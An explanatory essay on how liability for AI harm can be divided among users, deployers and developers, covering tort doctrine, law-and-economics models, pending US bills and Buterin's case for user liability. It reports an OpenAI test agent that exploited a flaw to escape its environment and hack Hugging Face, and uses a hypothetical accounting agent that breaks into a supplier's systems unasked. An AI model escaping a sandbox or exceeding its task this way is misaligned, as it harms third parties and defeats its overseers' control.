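# Liability for AI harm across users, deployers and developers, and the case that it suits decentralized approaches

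## What it means to regulate AI through accountability

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the victim bears the loss unless a court intervenes. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, which a court decides after the harm has happened. It shifts the loss from the victim to people or companies that helped cause it. Accountability rules combine liability with the duties that make it work, such as keeping records of what a system did and reporting incidents. A country that regulates AI mainly in this way lets people build, sell and use AI systems without asking permission first, but holds them responsible for the results.

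The alternative is to act before the harm. Legislators or agencies can set safety standards and check that companies meet them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also describes a stricter version, licensing, in which nobody may build or release a model without an authority's permission. A bill that US Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 comes close to licensing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would combine a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block models that officials consider unsafe. A pause goes further and halts or sharply slows AI development for everyone, for instance through limits on computing power.

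A licensing authority has to judge a model before anyone knows what it will do in use, whereas a court judges harm that has already happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as an advantage of liability where technology changes fast, because no regulator has to keep the requirements up to date ahead of the harm. But a lawsuit comes too late to protect its own victim, so liability prevents harm only to the extent that companies expect to pay damages and take care beforehand. Partly for such reasons, Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation by agencies if they could have only one. They see liability as a stopgap until such regulation exists and a supplement to it afterwards. In practice the two overlap. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anyone gets hurt, and if someone does get hurt, courts treat the broken rule as strong evidence of carelessness.

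### Where the proposal comes from

Vitalik Buterin's January 2025 essay "d/acc: one year later" (*d/acc*) makes the most direct case for putting liability first on the grounds of decentralization. Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many independent computers keep jointly). He had set out the underlying philosophy in late 2023 in "My techno-optimism", which he later discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

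The abbreviation d/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It is the view that people should speed up technology in ways that favour protective tools, such as vaccines and secure software, over harmful ones, without giving more power to central authorities, since those authorities can themselves be the source of the danger.

Buterin found the objection from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that a programme of building defences might do very well over half a century, but AI that matches human abilities could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, accelerating good technologies is not enough, and somebody also has to slow down the bad ones, which means regulation. Buterin therefore asked what regulation he would support if AI risk is high and the time left may be as little as five years.

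Two worries shaped his answer. The first was that rules tend to fit the technology of the day too closely. California's SB 1047, the main AI bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model near the state of the art for about $6 million. The second was that he thought armies were the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments by default exempt their own armies from safety rules. Liability addresses the first worry because it is not tied to a particular technology, but he conceded that it does not address the second.

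His first strategy was therefore liability. He would turn to the second, a hardware pause, only if he were convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary. This would be a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He called both strategies stopgaps that give defensive technology more time to develop. He also warned against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small players from innovating at all.

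### Users, deployers and developers

Buterin sorts the usual candidates for liability for AI harm into three groups. The user is the person or organisation that decides what an AI system is used for. The deployer is an intermediary that offers AI to users as a service or product. The developer is the firm, group or person that trains or builds the underlying model.

Suppose an accounting firm buys an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. The firm is the user, the software company that built and sells the agent is the deployer, and the AI laboratory that made the underlying model is the developer. The firm tells the agent to complete a client's accounts, but some invoices are missing. The agent finds that they are on the computers of one of the client's suppliers and breaks into the supplier's system to get them, though nobody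 told it to. The supplier loses $10 million. It is a third party, since it never used the agent and has no contract with the user, deployer or developer.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. The laboratory knows its model's limitations and known failures, but it does not know that an accounting firm will use the model to find missing invoices. The accounting firm understands that job better than anyone, but may know nothing of the failures the laboratory has seen. The software company between them adapts the model to accounting work, and is often smaller and less technically capable than the laboratory. There may be several such intermediaries in a row. Choosing among these parties is hard because none of them controls the whole chain.

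The three names describe roles, and one company can hold two or all of them. A laboratory that sells its own chatbot is both developer and deployer. When a laboratory tests its own agent, it is also the user. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes such a case from July 2026. OpenAI was running a security test on an agent powered by its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agent found a previously unknown software flaw in the test environment, used it to reach the internet, and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held all three roles because it had made the models, supplied the agent and set its task. Hugging Face was in the same position as the supplier in the accounting example, except that a single company was developer, deployer and user.

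The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently from the American debate. Under the Act's definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The accounting firm is therefore the deployer, while a private person who asks a chatbot for holiday advice is a user in the ordinary sense but not a deployer. The Act uses "provider" for those who develop a system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) separates model providers from system providers. In the example, the laboratory is a model provider and the software company is a system provider.

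### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Once the supplier knows who is in the chain, it still needs a legal ground for making one of them pay. In the United States, that ground would mostly come from tort law, under which injured people can sue those who harmed them.

Under negligence, people and companies are liable only if they took less than reasonable care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, everyone owes a duty of care to all whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. If the supplier sued the laboratory for negligence, it would have to prove that the laboratory had been careless, perhaps by releasing the model without testing whether it breaks into computers when something blocks its task. Courts look at precedent, expert opinion, statutes and the industry's own safety practices to decide what care was reasonable. If all three companies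 had taken reasonable care, the supplier would bear the $10 million itself. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But courts impose a duty of care against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so the supplier's claim could depend on whether its loss counts as damage to property. To consider separately who pays, assume that the supplier can recover its $10 million from somebody.

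Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it causes, however much care it took. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour must pay for the damage, no matter how good the fence was. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably come to count as one of these activities, though courts are slow to add new ones. Under strict liability, the supplier would need to prove that the agent caused the loss, and the laboratory could not use its testing record as a defence.

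Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the American version covers manufacturers, distributors and retailers of consumer products, so it could apply to both the laboratory and the software company. It combines several standards, in a mix that varies by state, and some are close to negligence even though people often call product liability strict. It is unclear whether the law covers AI because, as Ramakrishnan points out, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if software counts as a product, cases in which nobody sold or distributed anything would not be covered. OpenAI's test was one of these cases, so Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence.

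The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software and AI systems as products and makes the producer strictly liable for defects, including those that arise when a system keeps learning after its release. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a court will also presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

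### An open question in autumn 2026

In the United States, the choice between acting before harm and acting after it has become a matter of government policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also ruled out legal immunity for the laboratories, and Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that he held OpenAI's management responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wanted product liability to discipline the industry instead of an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

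The administration also addressed the reporting side of accountability. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify any consequences for companies that failed to do so.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent or on how careful an AI company has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. The main federal hacking statute is of little help because it requires proof of intent, and in the accounting example no human intended a break-in. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil,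 who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that present law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It says it is uncertain whether existing liability law is fit for purpose, partly because victims can rarely trace a harm to a particular design choice when companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

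This uncertainty weakens the administration's position more than the case for liability itself. A threat to sue is a poor deterrent if no company can tell whether it is the target. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) firmly supports making AI companies pay for the damage they cause, but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. He holds that liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. That is too strong, given how much negligence law already covers, but he is right that supporting liability is no reason to oppose safety rules.

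Some members of Congress set out to write the missing law. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Two earlier proposals differed on whether a developer must be at fault to be liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Their bill also covers those who operate agents, and the liability would be criminal as well as civil, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, first reported in Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold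 developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. In the accounting example, the supplier would have to show under the senators' bill that the laboratory's limits on hacking were inadequate, while under Trahan's the laboratory could owe the $10 million even if its limits were reasonable.

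## How the choice of who pays affects the care people take

The bills before Congress would place the cost of AI harm on different companies under different conditions. Economists compare such rules by how they change behaviour before anything goes wrong. By this measure, a rule works well if it leads people to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Compensating victims is a separate aim, and a rule can achieve one without the other.

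### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, about a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines holding the barge *Anna C* to its pier. The lines gave way, and the barge drifted into a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody knew it was leaking, so it sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. He reasoned that the answer depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P times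 L.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He held only that someone should have been aboard during working hours in a busy wartime harbour, and he left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Courts rarely have good figures for AI either, but the formula shows what they would need to know. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, it is useful to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it avoids.

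Suppose the agent in the accounting example has a 2 percent chance each year of breaking into the supplier's system and causing the $10 million loss. The expected harm is then $200,000 a year. The accounting firm can have an employee check the agent's actions before it takes them. The software company can limit which systems the agent can reach. The laboratory can retrain its model to make it less likely to break into computers when something blocks its task. Retraining costs $5 million once, or $5,000 for each of 1,000 similar customers.

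| Precaution, taken alone | Cost per customer | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected harm avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's checks | $30,000 a year | 1.2% | $80,000 |
| Deployer's limits on access | $20,000 a year | 0.8% | $120,000 |
| Developer's training fix | $5,000 once | 1.5% | $50,000 |

Each precaution passes Hand's test, but the training fix passes only because many customers benefit from it. The fix costs $5 million and spares each customer's victims $50,000 of expected harm a year. That would not be worthwhile for one customer, but with 100 customers the fix prevents $5 million of expected harm in the first year, which covers its cost.

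The separate savings add up to $250,000, which is more than the $200,000 of expected harm, so some of the precautions must stop the same break-ins. If the overlap were large enough, one of them would be a waste of money once the others were in place. If the overlap is smaller than that, and all three together cut the chance of a break-in to 0.2 percent, the precautions cost $55,000, with the whole training fix counted in the first year. The remaining expected harm is $20,000, for a total of $75,000. The total would be $100,000 if only the software company acted, and $200,000 if nobody did.

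### The cheapest cost avoider

To apply Hand's test, a court has to work out what each party should have done. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted to spare courts that work. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he proposed replacing fault with simple strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Because that party pays for both accidents and precautions, it has an incentive to compare them correctly, so the court doesn't have to. Calabresi wanted the law to keep down the costs of accidents and precautions, the cost of leaving a loss with someone who can't easily spread it, and the cost of running the legal system. Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that the cheapest cost avoider test was better than Hand's.

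The accounting example has no obvious cheapest cost avoider. The laboratory's fix costs the least per customer and avoids ten dollars of harm per dollar spent. The software company's limits avoid only six dollars per dollar spent but have the largest net gain, $100,000 compared with the laboratory's $45,000. Whichever company the court holds liable, the other two have no reason of their own to act. If the software company alone is liable and cannot influence the others, it will install only its own limits, and the total cost will be $100,000 instead of $75,000.

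In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) make this objection to European policy papers that look for "the appropriate party" to bear the loss. They argue that there need not be a single one, and that everyone who influences the risk should have a reason to reduce it. But holding one party liable is simpler, and Calabresi was right that simplicity is worth something. Extra legal costs could easily use up the $25,000 a year gained by involving all three companies in the example.

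### How much of an activity people undertake

Even careful people cause some accidents, and they cause more of them the more they do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two main liability rules differ in whether they make people take this into account. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing to a pedestrian she hits, so she ignores the remaining danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive, and people drive too much. Under strict liability, she pays whenever she causes an accident, so she drives only when the trip is worth more to her than the payments she can expect to make. For businesses, the effect works through prices. Strictly liable taxi drivers add the cost of accidents to their fares, so passengers take fewer rides.

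In the accounting example, $20,000 of expected harm remains each year after all three companies have taken their precautions. Under negligence, the supplier bears this harm. An accounting firm that gains $15,000 a year from the agent, after paying for it, will keep using it even though the expected harm to others is greater. If the software company is strictly liable, it will raise the agent's price by about $20,000 a year, and the firm will go back to doing the work by hand.

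Strict liability creates a similar problem among victims. If drivers must pay for every accident except those where the pedestrian was careless, pedestrians have a reason to cross the road carefully but no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both sides to choose the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The better rule is the one that restrains the side whose activity matters more. A supplier can hardly avoid keeping invoices on a computer, so for break-ins by agents the argument favours strict liability on the AI side.

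American courts would resist that conclusion if agents became common, since they generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and unusual. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that the activity be unusual. Applying that requirement to AI agents would be odd, because it would rule out strict liability just when heavy use of them had become a serious source of harm.

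Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to each party in the AI chain. They would make developers strictly liable, since developers know most about how their systems work, usually have money, and can spread losses across customers through prices. They would also apply strict liability to "backend operators", the closest match to deployers, who supply the continuing services an AI system depends on. "Frontend operators", the closest match to users, decide when and how to use a system. They would be liable only for fault, unless their use could cause severe harm and they had substantial control over the system. Users can do less to prevent accidents when a system is more autonomous, so placing a heavy burden on them achieves less.

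All three companies in the accounting example would then have a reason to take their precautions. But the scheme is based on theory, with no measurements of how AI companies respond to liability, and it assumes that developers can pay. It also limits developers' strict liability to risks that were predictable from what was known at the time. Li and colleagues fear that a wider rule would discourage useful work without preventing much harm. They may be right about risks nobody could have found, but a developer that pays only for predictable risks also has less reason to look for new ones.

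### Passing liability along by contract

Companies can rearrange liability among themselves, so the party the law names need not be the one that finally pays. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the classic analysis, using the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he has to pay the farmer that $3. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he will keep it only if it earns him more than that. If bargaining costs nothing, the law affects how money is divided between the two men but not the size of the herd.

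Economists call this result the Coase theorem, though according to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase never meant to offer a theorem and used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction. In practice, Coase explained, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If that costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they leave things as the law arranged them, so it can matter whom the law makes liable for AI harm.

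Companies in an AI supply chain can bargain fairly easily because they already have contracts with one another. A software company that is liable for break-ins can require its customers to check the agent's actions, or offer a discount to those who do. It can ask the laboratory to make the training fix or to promise to cover losses from the model's faults. If the law makes a wealthy accounting firm liable, the firm will pay the software company $20,000 for limits that save it $120,000. Where everyone in the chain can pay and negotiate, the law's initial choice of who is liable affects profits more than safety.

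The supplier is in a worse position. If nobody in the chain were liable, it wouldn't know to pay the accounting firm to run the checks, because it can't tell in advance whose agent will break into its computers. It also can't make a deal with every company that might own one. Li and colleagues see such cases as a reason for the law to impose liability where no contract exists. Contracts between the companies don't remove the supplier's rights either. A software company with thousands of customers will probably use standard terms, which may make the customer responsible for every loss. Those terms can settle which company bears the loss in the end, but the supplier never agreed to them and can still sue the software company.

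### When the liable party cannot pay

These bargains also depend on the liable party having the money it owes. A party that can't pay the full amount a court would award is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party will treat a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000 if $30,000 is all it owns. It may then take too little care, and may also take up risky activities it should have avoided.

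Suppose the accounting firm owns only $1 million and is the only company liable. Its expected payment is 2 percent of $1 million, or $20,000 a year, and the checks would reduce that to $12,000. The checks would save the firm $8,000 but cost it $30,000, so it skips them, even though they would reduce expected harm by $80,000.

Contracts do not fix this, because the firm has too little at stake to bargain for safety. The software company's limits on access would cost $20,000 but reduce the firm's own expected payment by only $12,000, so the firm won't pay for them. The limits would prevent harm worth six times their cost, but the software company does not adopt them because the law made the wrong company liable.

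How much a party must own before it has reason to take care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the checks lower the firm's chance of having to pay from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, so they are worth their $30,000 cost only if the firm has at least $3.75 million to lose. Under negligence, the checks free the firm from liability altogether, so $1.5 million is enough. Shavell therefore found negligence less vulnerable to the problem, but he assumed that taking care does not use up money the victim could otherwise collect. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* drops that assumption and reaches the opposite ranking, with more care under strict liability. A firm that expects to go bankrupt after an accident pays for precautions partly with money its victims could otherwise collect. In the accounting example, dropping the assumption lowers the threshold under strict liability only slightly,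 to about $3.7 million.

The firms that most need insurance have little reason to buy it. Even with the checks in place, full cover for the $10 million loss would cost the accounting firm at least $120,000 a year, while without insurance it expects to pay no more than $20,000. The law can make cover compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the firm runs the checks, it will charge $80,000 less when it does, and the firm will run them. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium is the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than when its own $1 million was at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of an activity even when it would be better for them to take part. This matters a good deal to anyone who favours liability for leaving AI open to small players.

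Another remedy is to extend liability to a party that has money and can influence one that does not. Shavell gives the example of employers, who may be liable for what their employees do. If the law makes a well-funded software company liable for its customers' break-ins, the company could lose the full $10 million and will want the checks. A customer's promise to reimburse the company helps little, because it is worth at most the customer's $1 million. But the company can design the agent to stop until an employee approves its next step, which works however poor the customer is. This remedy also has limits, since a large enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof.

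Companies can also try to escape liability by giving risky work to contractors with almost no assets to lose. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) points out that this can backfire, because a nearly bankrupt contractor takes poor care and may cause more liability than the company escapes. In the oil industry, contracting out decreased after the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to heavier liability. One industry is weak evidence for AI, where a company with little money can offer a powerful model through someone else's servers. Still, it shows that heavier liability doesn't always push work towards firms that can't pay.

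Some users have money but are impossible to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one, terms that earlier writers had used interchangeably. A rich user who expects victims to identify him one time in ten will treat a $10 million liability much like a $1 million one. Courts could in principle make up for this by awarding higher damages against the users who are identified, but that would not work against users who have no money. Contracts offer little help in either case. A company can impose conditions on a customer with an account, but not on a stranger who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and alter.

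Both problems strengthen the case for safety rules. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists them among four factors that decide between liability and regulation. The other two are administrative costs and whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk. An AI company may know far more than a regulator about its own model, which favours liability, but its users may be too poor to pay damages or too hard to find and sue.

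### Deliberate misuse

Nobody in the accounting example wanted the break-in. Suppose instead that an accountant orders the agent to break into the supplier's computers. People who agree on the economics so far still disagree about whether the software company or the laboratory should pay for the resulting harm.

Supporters of making companies pay for their customers' deliberate misuse start from the judgment-proof problem. Someone who does $10 million of damage on purpose rarely has $10 million, so if only the user is liable, the victim bears most of the loss. Supporters also argue that a few of a product's thousands of customers will always misuse it, and that the company that designs it is often the only one able to make misuse harder for all of them at once. A liable company can still sell its agent. If one customer in 1,000 causes a $10 million loss each year, the company can add $10,000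 to each customer's yearly price and keep selling to those who find the agent worth it. Liability also gives the company a reason to watch for suspicious instructions and turn away risky customers.

Opponents reply that safeguards work less well against malice than against carelessness. Careless users tend to make the same mistakes, so a single design change can prevent many of them, but a malicious user looks for a way around each safeguard, even though he could avoid the harm at no cost by leaving the supplier alone. The software company's limits cut the chance of an accidental break-in from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. If they cut the chance of a deliberate one only from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, they would cost $20,000 and prevent $10,000 of expected harm. Liability would then raise the price for honest customers even though the company had no worthwhile safeguard to install. Opponents also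 point out that a seller receives only part of the value its product creates, so it may withdraw a product that does more good than harm if the harm exceeds its own share of the good.

Raising prices only partly answers that last objection. Customers who gain a lot from a product will pay more for it, but people who benefit without buying it will not. A more promising compromise is to make the user who caused the harm pay first and the seller cover whatever that user cannot. Users with money would still face the full cost of what they do, and sellers would have a reason to guard against users who cannot pay. This would change little for small harms that users can pay for. It would help most where one person can cause far more damage than they can pay for and where safeguards or checks on customers can stop them. Much of the disagreement is about how often both conditions hold for AI. The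 compromise fits free open-weight models worst, because their developers have no price to raise, no customers to turn away and no control over the safeguards once somebody has downloaded the model.

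## When the user pays

Making the user pay avoids the difficulty with open-weight models, because it doesn't depend on developers controlling a model after they release it. Buterin has a different reason for targeting users first. He thinks liability gives them the best incentives, and he supports this with one claim about control and another about demand.

Buterin argues that "the user decides exactly how the AI is used", while the link between how a developer builds a model and what people later do with it is often unclear. He also argues that users who must pay for harm will want AI that keeps responding to their intentions, and will avoid systems that pursue goals on their own. He calls the kind he favours "mecha suits for the human mind", after the robotic armour of science fiction. Such a system would cause a catastrophe only if its user wanted one, whereas a self-directed system might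 cause one that nobody wanted. If he is right, user liability would steer the industry towards controllable AI without a regulator having to define it. He also expects user liability to give companies less reason for surveillance and closed models.

### A user who orders a crime

Suppose again that an accountant tells the agent to break into the supplier's computers. The user is clearly in control here, and the law treats him that way. A crime generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, and the accountant's conduct meets both requirements. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, describes a user's guilt as "essentially unchanged" by the AI's involvement, just as a burglar is no less guilty for having an accomplice. The supplier can also sue the accountant, and perhaps the accounting firm as his employer.

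The software company and the laboratory will rarely be guilty too. To convict them of aiding the break-in, prosecutors would have to prove that they meant to help it succeed, not just that they knew some customers misuse the product. Just Security contrasts two cases. Prosecutors convicted executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff edited prostitution ads to help advertisers escape detection. Four days into the trial of FedEx on charges of delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies, prosecutors dropped the case. A company that sells a general-purpose AI system on the same terms to everyone looks more like FedEx.

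The claim about demand offers no protection against deliberate crime, because a criminal also wants a tool that follows his intentions, and a mecha suit does that. Buterin's argument concerns AI that goes rogue. User liability can deter deliberate crime only through punishment. Prison deters people who have no money to lose, but it won't deter those who expect never to be found.

### A user who relies on a wrong answer

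Many users intend no harm but fail to check what the AI has told them. The best-documented examples are lawyers who cite court cases that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Such sanctions punish a breach of duties to the court and are not damages for negligence, but they establish that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its errors, whatever tool produced it.

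Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

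The penalties are usually mild, and many decisions contain only a warning. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, found monetary penalties in 158 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers that the database listed in October 2026. The median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204. Courts can also take away a lawyer's right to practise. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026 over four invented cases and other misconduct. She already owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so another fine might have had little effect.

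It is hard to tell how much these penalties deter. The database recorded far more cases in 2025 than in the year after *Mata*. The quarterly count then fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI, and told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". His explanation only weakly supports the idea that sanctions made lawyers careful. It fits the claim about demand better, since lawyers who risk sanctions have a reason to buy accurate tools, but ordinary competition between AI companies could have produced the same improvement. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents reached the courts in each quarter.

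Lawyers are also unusually easy to hold liable. The court knows who they are, and anyone can look up whether a case they cite exists. Hicks describes other errors that take longer to find, such as a real case that doesn't support the point, or an argument that concedes something the client didn't need to. As the crude errors disappear, a careful user will have to put more effort into checking and will find fewer errors.

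Professionals cannot always protect themselves by avoiding AI, either. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the panel's view that professionals may be liable both for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

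### When checking is worth the cost

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents an economic model of this problem. A professional is considering something profitable that might harm other people, such as building a bridge to a new design, and an AI system advises whether to go ahead. The advice is correct when the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The professional can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system reliable more often, but the professional knows only the general state of the technology and can't see whether the developer has done so.

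If the professional is liable, he checks exactly when checking is worthwhile, because he bears the whole loss when something goes wrong. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, since customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability to reduce the damages it expects to pay, but the professional has less reason to check. A professional with little reputation to lose will follow every favourable recommendation without checking, while one with a lot to lose may still check, or may refuse to use the AI at all.

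In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical illustration, going ahead earns the professional 4 units. Without advice, going ahead has a 30 percent chance of causing 20 units of harm to others and a reputational loss of 4 to the professional. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. The table applies their formulas to these values at two starting levels of reliability. Net value is the combined profit of the professional and the developer after all harm has been paid for.

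| Starting reliability | Who pays | Final reliability | Does the user check? | Chance of harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | User | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | User | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

Harm is rarer at both levels when the user pays. Developer liability is still the better rule at 80 percent, because checks cost money and lead users to abandon projects that would have gone well. With these values, developer liability becomes better once starting reliability rises above about 65 percent. In general, user liability can be better only if it leads to worthwhile checking, and developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

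De Chiara and colleagues also considered making the user liable unless he checked, in which case the developer pays. This rule encourages checking, sometimes too much, and the user must be able to prove in court that he checked.

Buterin's claim about demand is weaker if users can't see how reliable a system is. Users who must pay for harm would like a safer system, but they can't reward a developer for making one if it looks the same as the others. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, user liability leads both users and developers to the best choices if users can see how reliable the system is. Buterin's argument therefore needs something like public test results or incident reports. Customers can see invented citations, which may be why the tools improved even though the sanctions fell on lawyers. A single accounting firm is much less likely to notice that its agent has a 2 percent yearly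 chance of breaking into someone's computers. The model exaggerates the problem, however, because it covers a single sale and leaves out the reputation a developer can build over years.

### An agent that does something nobody asked for

In the original accounting example, the firm chose the agent, the task and perhaps the agent's access to other systems, but it did not choose the break-in. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems make decisions that neither their developers nor those who use them can entirely foresee. It is an exaggeration to say that the user of such a system decides exactly how it is used.

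Under negligence, the supplier would have to prove that the firm was careless, perhaps because it let the agent act without any checks. The firm might reply that nobody could have foreseen a break-in, though that has been harder to believe since OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). But the firm can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of the other companies.

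If a human bookkeeper had broken in, the firm might have had to pay even if it had been careful, because employers are vicariously liable for many wrongs their employees commit at work. The UK panel, whose statement does not bind the courts, concluded that English law does not extend this rule to software. Mishcon de Reya explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel also thought that courts are more likely to hold a developer liable the more its system does without human input.

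American law is less settled. The Supreme Court held in 1909 that a company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security expects that companies will become more likely to be prosecuted under this rule for the acts of their AI agents. The break-in benefited the accounting firm, which got its invoices, but it is doubtful that hacking was within the scope of the agent's job. A court would also have to find the intent that the federal hacking statute requires. The Hawley–Murphy bill would address some of this uncertainty by covering those who operate agents.

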